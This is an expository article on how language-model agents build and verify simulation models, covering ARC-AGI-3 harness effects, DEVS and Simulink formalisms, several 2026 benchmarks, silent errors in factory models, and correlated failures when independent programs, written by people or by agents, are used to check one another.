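### Finding the rules by playing

An agent that can interact with a system can also learn from how the system responds. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can work out, without a description, how an unfamiliar system behaves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The agent learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to discover what the coloured shapes are, what its actions do and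 what counts as winning.

An agent's score on each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the agent takes, squared, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

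Scores rose steeply within six months, but they depend heavily on the harness:

| Date (2026) | Language model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, common prompt only | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0%, self-reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
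| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used in September. With the Standard harness, the language model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two features greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

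The gap between Astra's two scores is relevant to abstraction. Under the Standard harness, the language model must decide which facts about the game will matter later, and it loses any that it leaves out of its notes. A plausible explanation for the gap is that Astra could usually work out the rules but did not always write down enough of them.

Its notes were still often good abstractions. In one game, Astra reduced the grid's 4,096 cells to a turn number, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything, and the direction the player faced. That works if these facts are enough to predict the effect of the next move, which is the condition for a homomorphism. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to model a maze, its guards and their patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game.

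Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), requires the language model to identify the objects and variables, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. People supplied this method, though not the rules of any game. The 99% score warrants some caution because ARC Prize has not verified it, the public games are easier than the private ones, and Zeng and colleagues used another language model to rerun every game that scored below 80, keeping the better result. Harnesses can also work far better on some games than on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

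These results are good evidence that an agent can build a usable model of a small, unfamiliar system without a library of components for it. A clinic is harder to abstract. The games are deterministic and change only when the agent acts, so the agent can attribute any change to its own action. In a clinic, patients arrive whatever the modeller does, and two Mondays that start under the same conditions can produce different queues. The designers also made each game small enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes, and because they wrote each game as a short program, a short exact model of it is known to exist. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

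In a game, the agent also gets a signal when it completes a level, which shows that its abstraction was good enough to do so. A modeller studying a clinic gets no such signal after rightly keeping two types of patient separate or wrongly merging them.

### Noticing that the question is wrong

JutulGPT's questions about the reservoir show that an agent can notice when a request is incomplete, at least when the user has told it to consult. It is harder to notice when a complete request is the wrong one. Suppose the clinic's manager is worried about patients who wait too long, but asks only what share of the day the clinician is busy. An agent could use the merged model to answer "80%", with no error in the code or the output, and the manager might conclude that there is capacity to spare.

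A program can detect some mismatches automatically. Zeigler and Sarjoughian define a relation called applicability, which holds when it makes sense to apply an experimental frame to a model. A program could use this relation to reject a request for waiting times from a model that has no queue. The same check would not reject the manager's question, because the merged model has a clinician whose busy time can be measured.

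An agent would have to know why the manager is asking before it could object. ARC-AGI-3 tests what looks like a similar skill, because agents must infer an unstated goal, but the designers built that goal into the game and an agent can confirm its guess by winning. The factory study offers little evidence either way, because the researchers meant its tasks to be complete.

A direct test would give agents some requests with a known flaw, such as two requirements that contradict each other or a measurement that can't inform the stated decision. It would also need sound requests, because an agent that queried everything would catch every flaw but be of little use to the manager. Each request would have to include the decision at stake, because a human modeller given only "what share of the day is the clinician busy?" would have to ask what the figure was for.

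## Writing the model in a formal language and as a program

A programmer given the rule "Patients see the clinician in order of arrival" still has to decide what happens if somebody arrives at the exact moment a consultation ends. Formal modelling languages have a fixed set of parts, and a modeller who fills them all in has settled questions like this one.

### The clinic in DEVS

Zeigler introduced DEVS, the Discrete Event System Specification, in 1976 as a general language for systems that change at separate moments. Its smallest unit is the atomic model, a component that contains no others. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines a version called Parallel DEVS, in which an atomic model has eight parts. The table shows these parts for one clinician with a queue. A separate component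 generates the arrivals and draws each consultation length at random, so the clinician's own rules involve no chance.

| Part | For the clinician |
|---|---|
| Inputs, X | A patient arrives, with a name and a consultation length |
| Outputs, Y | A patient leaves, with a name |
| States, S | The list of patients present, in order of arrival, and σ, the minutes until the current consultation ends |
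| Time advance, ta(s) | σ, or infinity if nobody is present |
| Output function, λ(s) | The name of the first patient on the list |
| Internal transition, δint(s) | Remove the first patient. If anyone is left, set σ to the next patient's consultation length |
| External transition, δext(s, e, x) | Add the new patient to the end of the list. If the list was empty, set σ to the new consultation length. Otherwise subtract e, the minutes since the last event, from σ |
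| Confluent transition, δcon(s, x) | If an arrival coincides with the end of a consultation, make the internal transition first, then the external one with e = 0 |

The component stays in a state for the time set by the time advance, then sends its output and makes the internal transition. If a patient arrives before that time is up, the component makes the external transition instead.

This example adds a third patient to the two from the first clinic example. Ana arrives at minute 0 for 20 minutes, Ben at minute 9 for 6 minutes, and Cara at minute 20 for 10 minutes.

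| Minute | Event | Output | Patients present | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana arrives | none | Ana | 20 |
| 9 | Ben arrives | none | Ana, Ben | 11 |
| 20 | Ana's consultation ends and Cara arrives | Ana leaves | Ben, Cara | 6 |
| 26 | Ben's consultation ends | Ben leaves | Cara | 10 |
| 36 | Cara's consultation ends | Cara leaves | nobody | none (time advance infinite) |

Ana stays for 20 minutes, Ben for 17 and Cara for 16.

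The external transition must subtract the elapsed time because Ana has already had nine of her 20 minutes when Ben walks in. A program that skipped the subtraction would restart her 20 minutes when Ben arrived and again when Cara did, keeping her until minute 40 without any error message. A consultation of s minutes would end only after s minutes with no arrival, which takes 15(e^(s/15) − 1) minutes on average (e is the mathematical constant). If consultation times were exponential with a mean of 12 minutes, patients would instead spend an average of 60 minutes in consultation. A new patient arrives every 15 minutes on average, so the queue would grow without limit.

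At minute 20 the component produces its output before the transition, while Ana is still first on the list. If the transition came first, the output would show Ben leaving six minutes too early. Processing Cara's arrival before or after Ana's departure makes no difference to anyone's stay. The order would matter if the waiting room held only one person, because if Cara's arrival came first, Ben would still be in the waiting room and Cara would have to go home.

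A coupled model joins components and has no states or rules of its own. For the clinic, it would contain the arrivals, the clinician and a recorder that calculates how long each patient stays, along with a list of which outputs go to which inputs.

### Equations and block diagrams

DEVS suits a queue, which changes in jumps. The clinic's temperature, which matters for the heating bill, changes continuously. Suppose the building loses 100 watts for every degree by which the inside temperature T exceeds the outside temperature U. With a heater of P watts and a heat capacity C, the temperature follows

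C · dT/dt = P − 100(T − U)

In Modelica, a language for modelling physical devices, the modeller enters this equation as it stands, without having to specify which quantity to calculate from which. If it is 5 degrees outside and the inside temperature is steady, the modeller can use the same equation to calculate that a 1,500-watt heater keeps the clinic at 20 degrees, or that keeping it at 20 degrees takes 1,500 watts.

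A Simulink model is a diagram of blocks, each of which calculates an output from its inputs. One block would subtract U from T, another would multiply by 100, and an integrator would add up the net heat over time. The diagram takes power as its input and gives temperature as its output, so an engineer has to redraw it to calculate power from temperature. *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) contrasts signal-flow systems like this one with equation-based systems.

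Each language prevents certain mistakes. A DEVS component can affect another only by sending it a message, so the arrivals component can't directly shorten a consultation. Time advances are never negative, so no component can schedule an event in the past. The mathematical definition guarantees both rules, but a careless programmer can still break the first in a Python library for DEVS. When a Modelica user connects a heater to a room, the software adds an equation that makes the heat flows at the connection sum to zero, so no heat can disappear between the two. Modelica software also won't run a model that has fewer equations than unknowns. In Simulink, an input accepts only one signal, so two blocks can't both set the heater's power, and a list of three numbers can't go into a block that takes two.

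None of this prevents factual errors. All three languages would accept a model in which the building loses 10 watts per degree instead of 100.

### Writing code directly or filling in a form

An agent can write the whole program in a general-purpose language such as Python, or it can fill in an intermediate representation, a structured description with fixed fields that a fixed translator turns into code. For the clinic, the description might need only four entries: exponential arrivals with a mean gap of 15 minutes, service in order of arrival, one clinician, and exponential consultations with a mean of 12 minutes.

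The agent can't forget to subtract the elapsed time from a consultation, because the translator's developers already wrote that line. The clinic manager can read four entries more easily than 100 lines of Python, and the same entries always produce the same program. The drawback, as with the Model Base, is that the agent can describe only what has a field. It may leave out patients who give up, and the translator will still produce a working program. In Python the agent could add those patients, but it could also make a mistake in any line.

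Liang and Zhao's SimuAgent is close to this second route. Simulink stores its diagrams in a verbose XML format that also records how they look. SimuAgent replaces it with a Python dictionary that keeps the blocks, their main parameters and their connections. In one example, this reduced a model from about 43,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) to 2,700. Software checks the signal types, parameter ranges and wiring in Python before porting the model to Simulink.

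Liang and Zhao trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to work this way. They report an average success rate of 51.89% on SimuBench, their collection of 5,300 tasks, but that average includes editing models and answering questions about them. SimuAgent succeeded in building 39.71% of models with up to 12 blocks from scratch, and 11.71% of larger ones. GPT-4o, a much larger language model working with the XML, reached 36.79% and 8.50%.

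The dictionary accounts for little of this improvement, which Liang and Zhao attribute to their training method. Before training, the small model averaged 25.29% as SimuAgent and 26.57% when prompted directly. Both language models were old by 2026, so the low rates on larger diagrams are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

Other systems take a middle course, in which the language model writes a plan and then writes the code from it. DEVS-Gen, by Chen and colleagues, first has the language model divide the system into components and specify the ports through which they exchange messages. The language model then writes each component separately. In another request, it extracts the port and parameter names used in the finished components, in case they differ from the plan, before writing the coupled model that joins the components. Once their ports are fixed, the components don't depend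 on each other's code, so DEVS-Gen can write them at the same time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, this made the code-writing stage 4.7 times as fast.

No fixed translator guarantees that the code follows the plan here, so finding out whether planning helps takes an experiment. Chen and colleagues ran one with seven scenarios, including a barbershop, a light railway and an epidemic. A program's operational score is the share of test cases in which it finishes in time and writes its log in the required format. Its behavioural score is the average share of rules that the log satisfies, such as how long a service should take or which event must come before another. A test case in which the program fails to run gets a behavioural score of zero.

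They compared three ways of writing the program without running it:

| Method | GLM-4.7, operational | GLM-4.7, behavioural | Qwen3-30B, operational | Qwen3-30B, behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free-form script | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| One script using a DEVS library | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| DEVS-Gen | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Requiring the DEVS library made the programs worse when the language models wrote everything at once. They had to follow the formalism's rules as well as represent the system, and their training data probably contained far more ordinary Python than DEVS. When a plan divided up the work, both language models did better with DEVS than with free-form code.

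The case for DEVS-Gen is weaker with a stronger language model. With GPT-5.2, DEVS-Gen had a behavioural score of 0.87, while OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that wrote its programs without such a plan, scored 0.90. Chen and colleagues also report that coding agents got stuck in endless debugging before reaching an 80% success rate, whereas DEVS-Gen approached 100%. But this result pools four language models, and OpenHands had an operational score of only 0.28 with one of them, Llama 4. Averaged over the other three, OpenHands scored 0.94 and DEVS-Gen 0.89.

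Chen and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found that DEVS-Gen's mistakes were mostly local. Weaker language models sometimes confused the order of the output and the internal transition, the mistake that would make Ben leave the clinic at minute 20.

### Running the model while writing it

DEVS-Gen delivers a program without running it, while most coding agents run their programs and fix the errors they find. How much running the code helps seems to depend on the language model and the task. In the DEVS-Gen experiments, OpenHands with GPT-5.2 had a behavioural score of 0.91 without running its code and 0.90 when it could run it. With GLM-4.7, running the code raised the score from 0.75 to 0.91.

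The effect was much larger in Simulink. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten tasks that it could already do well, one from each of ten engineering fields. With all its tools, it scored 78.46 out of 100. When it could build and compile models but not simulate them, it scored 7.88 and delivered a model file in only 53% of attempts.

Choosing tasks on which the agent had done well probably exaggerates the drop slightly, but not nearly enough to explain it. The difference from DEVS-Gen more likely comes from the kind of task. A DEVS-Gen scenario is a fairly short Python program whose description specifies nearly every number. An aircraft or a motor with feedback control can be wired correctly and still become unstable, which is hard to see from the diagram.

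*ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around running the model. One agent writes a plan with 13 fixed sections, and a second turns the plan into a program for the physics engine Chrono. The system runs the program in three passes, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The first calculates only the motion, the second renders one still image per camera, and the third records the full video. Another agent describes the video, and a reviewing agent compares that description with the recorded motion and the plan. If the reviewing agent finds a problem, the coding agent changes one thing and the system starts again.

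In a simulated dining room, apples shot out of the fruit bowl and landed on the floor. To save computing time, the physics engine used a simplified collision shape that partly filled the bowl's hollow. The agent spotted the apples in the video and changed the collision shape to an open box, while keeping the bowl's appearance. The program had no coding error, so a check of the code alone would probably have missed the problem.

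Repairs don't always bring the program closer to a solution. Wang and colleagues found that the repair loop can move from one fault to another, and a simulated city with 130 generated objects took 11 attempts.

### A model that runs and a model that meets its requirements

SimuVerity measures how many models fail at each stage, from delivering a file to meeting the requirements. Zhang and colleagues gave six agent systems 101 written specifications, from battery packs to biomedical devices, and had each system attempt every task three times. Each attempt had to pass three tests in order: the agent had to deliver a file, the file had to compile and simulate, and the model had to contain the required parts and connections and produce usable results. Models that passed all three got a score out of 100, based on scenarios the agents hadn't seen.

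| Language model and harness | Delivered | Ran | Qualified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.72% | 86.47% | 76.90% | 42.86 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 98.68% | 94.72% | 75.58% | 41.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 97.03% | 88.12% | 61.39% | 28.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code | 89.77% | 80.86% | 53.80% | 25.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code | 96.04% | 48.18% | 13.20% | 4.98 |
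| Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code | 30.36% | 13.53% | 6.27% | 1.60 |

GPT-5.5 produced a working simulation in almost 95% of attempts but scored less than half of the possible points. The score is a weighted geometric mean of up to six aspects of performance, including accuracy, robustness and response to sudden changes, so strong results can't fully make up for weak ones. For example, two equally weighted aspects at 90 and 40 give √(90 × 40) = 60, while an ordinary average would give 65. If any aspect is zero, the whole score is zero.

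Opus 4.8's qualified models averaged 82 for output quality but about 60 each for accuracy, robustness across operating conditions, and response and recovery after a change. Their output tended to be well-behaved but to miss the required values or get worse under harder conditions. Reference systems built or selected by humans scored 96.01 on the same tests, so the tasks were achievable.

This figure measures something different from the factory study's success rate, which looks much better. The factory agents used a newer language model and assembled their simulations from tested parts, and those simulations had to match a reference on a few averages. A SimuVerity model can pass many of its tests and still score 50.

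Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether a good model has to resemble the reference. Experts sorted 95 of Opus 4.8's models by how closely their structure matched the reference system's. Among the models that qualified, the closest group averaged 59.80 and the most different group, which had only about nine models, averaged 61.20. Seven of the 39 models that closely resembled their reference scored zero. SimuBench relies partly on similarity to a reference, so its success rates may count some sound designs as failures and some bad ones as successes.

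A score based on requirements depends on how well people have turned those requirements into tests. The tests seem to have worked here, since two experts rated 30 of the models without seeing the scores and their ranking closely matched the automatic one (rank correlation 0.94). But the scores don't cover everything an engineer would care about, such as layout. Of the 31 Opus models that scored at least 70 in one round, experts judged eight to have a severely disordered layout, which would make the wiring hard for an engineer to check.

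Wang and colleagues measured ChronoAgentic's success rate differently, by having a language model judge videos of its simulations. They used 80 short prompts, such as "A basketball hits the ground after being dropped," from PhyWorldBench, a benchmark for video generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the right objects appeared and behaved as the benchmark required. ChronoAgentic passed on 82.5% of the prompts, and the best of ten video generators passed on 52.5%. ChronoAgentic also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe its own videos, so agreement between the model's descriptions and its judgments may have raised the score.

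All 14 simulations that failed had passed ChronoAgentic's internal review. Five of them involved fluids or loose particles. In one, a cork bobbed in a glass of water, but the water was a rigid transparent block and a formula supplied the buoyancy. The cork's movement might be roughly right, but the surface couldn't splash or ripple. The judge rejected this simulation, but it also rejected one of a breaking twig on the grounds that the twig bent, although the twig was made of rigid pieces that couldn't bend. The benchmark's criteria for an icicle required it to bend but also ruled out any visible bending before it broke, so no simulation could have passed.

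None of these four studies compared an agent's model with measurements from a real system. DEVS-Gen judged models by whether they satisfied rules taken from a description, SimuBench by whether they resembled a reference, SimuVerity by whether they passed engineering tests, and ChronoAgentic by whether they looked right on video.

### What people had written beforehand

In the DEVS-Gen experiments, people had already done much of the formalisation. Chen and colleagues took existing models written by human experts and wrote a specification of 507 to 966 words for each, covering its behaviour and the exact format of its inputs and outputs. The specification for one scenario, a network protocol that resends lost packets, even defines how the channel loses them. Each channel stores a number x, which starts at 42. Whenever a packet arrives, the channel replaces x with the remainder when 17x + 11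 is divided by 100, and it drops the packet if the new number is below 10. The first four numbers are 25, 36, 23 and 2, so every correct program must drop the fourth packet. This rule avoids the mismatch in random numbers that affected the reservoir study.

Chen and colleagues made the descriptions this strict to test programming separately from finding out what a user wants. The language model still had to choose the components. For the network protocol, it made the timer for resending packets a separate component, although the description had mentioned it only as part of the sender's behaviour. The language model had a DEVS library, an example program and detailed coding rules to work from.

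For SimuVerity, experts ran each reference system, recorded how it behaved and wrote the specification from that record. They also designed the 595 test scenarios and the scoring. The agents could use Simulink's existing blocks but had no example models. SimuAgent could search a collection of information about common blocks, and its training used reference models and answers.

ChronoAgentic had more built-in knowledge of its simulator than the other systems did. Its library of instructions covers recurring tasks such as adding a motor or a vehicle, and Wang and colleagues calibrated it against more than 100 expert-written simulations. About 30 kinds of automatic check catch known mistakes before a program runs. The planning agent must use a fixed vocabulary, with terms such as "PLACE-ON" and "LEFT-OF", to describe where objects go, and it derives the coordinates from these terms by set rules.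 Software then calculates the heights of supporting surfaces and checks for overlaps. As with the four-entry clinic, the agent can't specify an arrangement that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

During a run, an operator also supplied any value that the planning agent needed but couldn't find, such as a mass or the length of the simulation, before the coding began. ChronoAgentic has an automatic mode in which the agent makes these choices alone, but in the benchmark runs it could ask the operator. Some of the preparation may need fewer people in future, because the causes of failed attempts go back into the instruction library and mistakes that software can detect become new checks.

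## Checking the program, and keeping the check independent

Verification needs something to compare the program with, but it doesn't need measurements from the real clinic. Modellers mostly use mathematical results, limiting cases with an obvious answer, traces (printed lists of every event in a short run) and separately built reference models.

### A clinic program with a hidden defect

Suppose an agent writes the clinic program so that every consultation lasts the average 12 minutes, instead of drawing a random length for each. The program runs without an error message but reports an average stay of 36 minutes, when the correct figure is 60.

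Both figures follow from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which gave an average wait of 24 minutes if every consultation takes exactly 12 minutes, and 48 minutes if consultation lengths are exponentially distributed. Adding the patient's own consultation, which averages 12 minutes, brings the average stays to 36 and 60 minutes. The table shows what some common checks would find.

| Check | Correct program | Defective program | Reveals the defect? |
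|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs to the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patients leaving per hour | 4 | 4 | No |
| Clinician busy | 80% | 80% | No |
| Patients present = stay ÷ 15 | 4 = 60 ÷ 15 | 2.4 = 36 ÷ 15 | No |
| Average stay with hardly any arrivals | 12 min | 12 min | No |
| Six arrivals an hour | Queue keeps growing | Queue keeps growing | No |
| Trace of consultation lengths | 3.1, 20.4, 8.7 … | 12, 12, 12 … | Yes |
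| Average stay from the formula | 60 min | 36 min | Yes |
| Average stay in a reference model | 60 min | 36 min | Yes, if its builder used random lengths |

The fourth check is Little's law, which relates the average number of patients present to their average stay. The defective program passes it because it correctly simulates a clinic different from the intended one.

Whether a check finds the defect also depends on how it is done. The two limiting cases, hardly any arrivals and too many, don't reveal it if the modeller looks only at averages and queues. Individual patients' times would reveal it, because when hardly anyone arrives, 63% of patients should leave within 12 minutes, but in the defective program nobody leaves in under 12 minutes. A trace can also miss the defect. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, the modeller fixed the three consultation lengths, so the trace tests the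 queue but never runs the faulty line.

The formula works only for simple models. If the model includes the clinician's lunch break, a modeller can remove it, compare the program with the formula and put it back, but this doesn't test the break. A reference model can include the break, but it has to be built separately, and its builder might also have read "12-minute consultations" as exactly 12 minutes.

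### Silent errors in the factory study

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira measured how many of an agent's errors such checks catch. Their 18 factory tasks ranged from a single machine to two real production lines with published data. They set four tasks aside while designing the agent's interface so that they couldn't tune the interface to those tasks. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempted each task three times, with limits of 30 minutes, 150 tool calls and five million tokens per attempt. Further runs used an earlier interface or left out some of the tools, bringing the total to 243 attempts.

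The researchers' software judged a model by running it and the reference model 100 times each. The model passed only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between their results lay entirely inside the margin of 5% or 15%, so it couldn't pass just because its results were too noisy to show a difference.

Of the 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model and six ran out of tokens. The other 30 produced what Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira call silent errors, which are models that run but give wrong results, like the 36-minute clinic. On the benchmark's final interface, Opus succeeded in 46 of 54 attempts and Sonnet in 43. This difference is too small to show that either was better.

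SimuLean has a build-and-run gate, which builds each model, runs it briefly and rejects it if it reports an error or gets stuck. The gate rejected none of the 216 attempts that used it. The researchers also put 45 defects into correct models, and the gate caught four, all of them missing connections that brought a closed production line to a halt. Models with wrong routes, units or capacities still ran, so the gate accepted them.

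| Agents' mistake | Models |
|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 |
| Demand doubled a second time | 9 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 |
| Priority rule added that the task did not contain | 2 |
| Forklift handled loads differently from the task | 1 |

In the most common mistake, the agent stopped the machines but not the operator during the operator's break. An operator with a half-finished part kept working on it through the break, so the operator was busy 94% of the time in the model instead of 88%. The doubled demand came from a task description that said demand "has doubled", supplied with a model that already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled it again, and no agent asked what the sentence meant. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira classify this task as ambiguous, so its wording is partly to blame.

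The researchers then wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, such as whether parts disappear and whether Little's law holds. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid models. The count of 16 overstates how well the checks work, because the researchers already knew which mistakes had occurred when they wrote the checks, and a single check, for workers who are busy at a stopped machine, caught all 15 break errors. The sixteenth flag was a side effect of a short test run, so the other seven checks found none of the agents' mistakes for the right reason.

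The study defines a silent error as a disagreement with the reference model, so comparison with that model necessarily revealed all 30. The comparison also caught 32 of the 45 deliberate defects, which are a fairer test. Some of the remaining 13 may have had little effect on the quantities it measured.

On the final interface, Opus took a median of 2.0 minutes to produce a valid model, at an estimated $1.14 per valid model. The two researchers built models for two of the tasks by hand in 12 to 14.5 minutes each, while the agent's medians for the same tasks were 1.5 and 1.4 minutes. People also make silent errors. One of the researchers typed an average into a field meant for a rate and had to correct both of his models.

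Writing the program from scratch in SimPy took even less compute. On six tasks, all 18 of Opus's SimPy programs were valid, compared with 15 of 18 SimuLean models. A typical SimPy attempt used 40,000 tokens and took 32 seconds, while a typical SimuLean attempt used 1.5 million tokens and took 109 seconds. All three SimuLean failures were the break error. The SimPy instructions defined "busy" as working on a part, which almost rules that error out, so the higher success rate may be due to the instructions rather than SimPy.

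### The welding workshop

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also gave Opus a job of the size a plant engineer might set. It had to model a workshop that welds joints for jackets, the steel frames that support offshore wind turbines, from a specification of about 2,400 words. The workshop has 13 operators, a welding robot, four overhead cranes and two rail carts, and some parts go back for rework. Experts had already published a model of it in FlexSim, a commercial simulator. Opus built the workshop six times in SimuLean and three times in SimPy, and later did the same again from a corrected specification. The main result is the number of working days per jacket:

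| Model | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' FlexSim model | 4.84 | 4.98 |
| Three agent models in SimPy | 5.11–5.14 | 5.00 |
| Six agent models in SimuLean | 4.86–5.12 | 4.96–5.00 |

In the first round, the three SimPy programs agreed closely with one another but were about 6% slower than the experts' model. A mistake by one agent would not explain a difference shared by all three, so the researchers went through the FlexSim model stage by stage. They found that fitting the short tubes onto a joint occupied the crane in the wrong part of the building. After they corrected this, all nine new agent models came within 0.4% of the experts' result.

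The routing error was a real discovery, but it doesn't fully explain the 6%. The first specification copied the crane rule from the FlexSim model, so the agents programmed the same wrong rule. The corrections then made the experts' model slower and the SimPy programs faster. Between the rounds, the researchers also changed two of the specification's rules for moving materials to match the FlexSim model, which may account for some of the close agreement at the end. That agreement also doesn't show that the models match a real workshop, because the researchers compared models only with other models.

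Agreement with the published figure would have been misleading in the first round too. In the SimuLean models closest to the published 4.84 days, the agents had simplified some of the rules, so anyone using that figure as the test would have preferred the simplified models.

In the first round, SimPy runs took an average of 14 minutes and cost about $2, while SimuLean runs took about 103 minutes and cost $39. SimuLean also produced a 3D model that an engineer can inspect without reading code. The researchers estimate that an engineer would need about two weeks for the same work, though they didn't measure this.

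People supplied much of what the checking needed. They set the tasks and the standard for passing them, and decided what to investigate when results differed. For the workshop, they took the data from the FlexSim model, and one of the model's original authors wrote the specification. People also restarted the SimuLean sessions with a fixed message when they reached their limits, but nobody helped with the models themselves.

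### When two checks count as two

Let e be the share of models that a builder gets wrong, and m the share of those wrong models that a checker misses. Suppose for simplicity that the checker accepts every correct model. Out of all models, a share of e × m is wrong and accepted, and a share of 1 − e is right and accepted. The chance that an accepted model is wrong is therefore

em / (em + 1 − e)

If the builder gets 10% of models wrong, and the checker accepts 10% of the wrong models and all of the correct ones, then checking reduces the share of wrong models among those accepted from 10% to about 1.1% (0.01 / 0.91).

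The result depends on measuring m, the checker's miss rate, using this builder's errors. A checker that misses 10% of errors in general may miss far more of those that come from a misreading it shares with the builder. Suppose it shares half of the builder's errors and always misses those, and misses 10% of the rest. Then m = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and 5.8% of accepted models are wrong.

Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. The last column of this table shows the result for three checkers, assuming that all three must accept the model and that they share the same blind spots but otherwise miss errors independently.

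| Builder's errors that the checkers share | Accepted models wrong, one checker | Accepted models wrong, three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's counts allow a rough estimate, although their study was not designed to test this. On the final interface, Opus delivered 53 models, of which seven, or 13%, were wrong. Suppose a factory had accepted a model only if another Opus attempt at the same task agreed with it. The three attempts at each of 18 tasks make 54 pairs. In 44 pairs both models were valid, and in six both contained the same mistake. If models with the same mistake give the same results, the factory would have accepted 50 pairs, of which 12% would have been wrong, barely less than the 13% without the second build.

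Pairing Opus with Sonnet instead leaves about 11% wrong. These figures depend on only two tasks, the operator's break and the doubled demand, so other tasks could give quite different results. But they show that a second build may add little if both agents read the same text the same way. A SimPy rebuild would have exposed the break error, probably because its instructions were clearer.

### Twenty-seven programs by people working apart

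Long before language models, engineers tried to make software reliable by using several independently written programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Some engineers also proposed accepting test outputs whenever two versions matched, without working out the right answers. Rebuilding a simulation to check it relies on the same idea.

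*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing them with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted 28th version.

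The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. Given how often each one failed, two or more should have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. They did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the programmers had to test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. The specification wasn't at fault. Programmers working separately still made the same mistake because the second case is easy to overlook. Students at the two universities also made some of the same mistakes.

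Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than those published for their critics' experiments. Results from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities had also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson added that people who write tests may well make the same mistakes as the programmers, in which case more testing would not remove the shared faults.

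Knight and Leveson report that voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed on average in 0.004% of cases, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.0001%, so assuming independence would have understated it by a factor of nearly 40.

### The same mistakes in different language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They had 23 language models, each in one of five harnesses, write the interceptor program in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of the 48 then made no errors in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

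Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the one needed to contain them. Programs made this mistake in all three languages and across several harnesses.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173. Voting can remove a fault that only one program has, but not one that two of the three share. Ron and colleagues report that 68% of all possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

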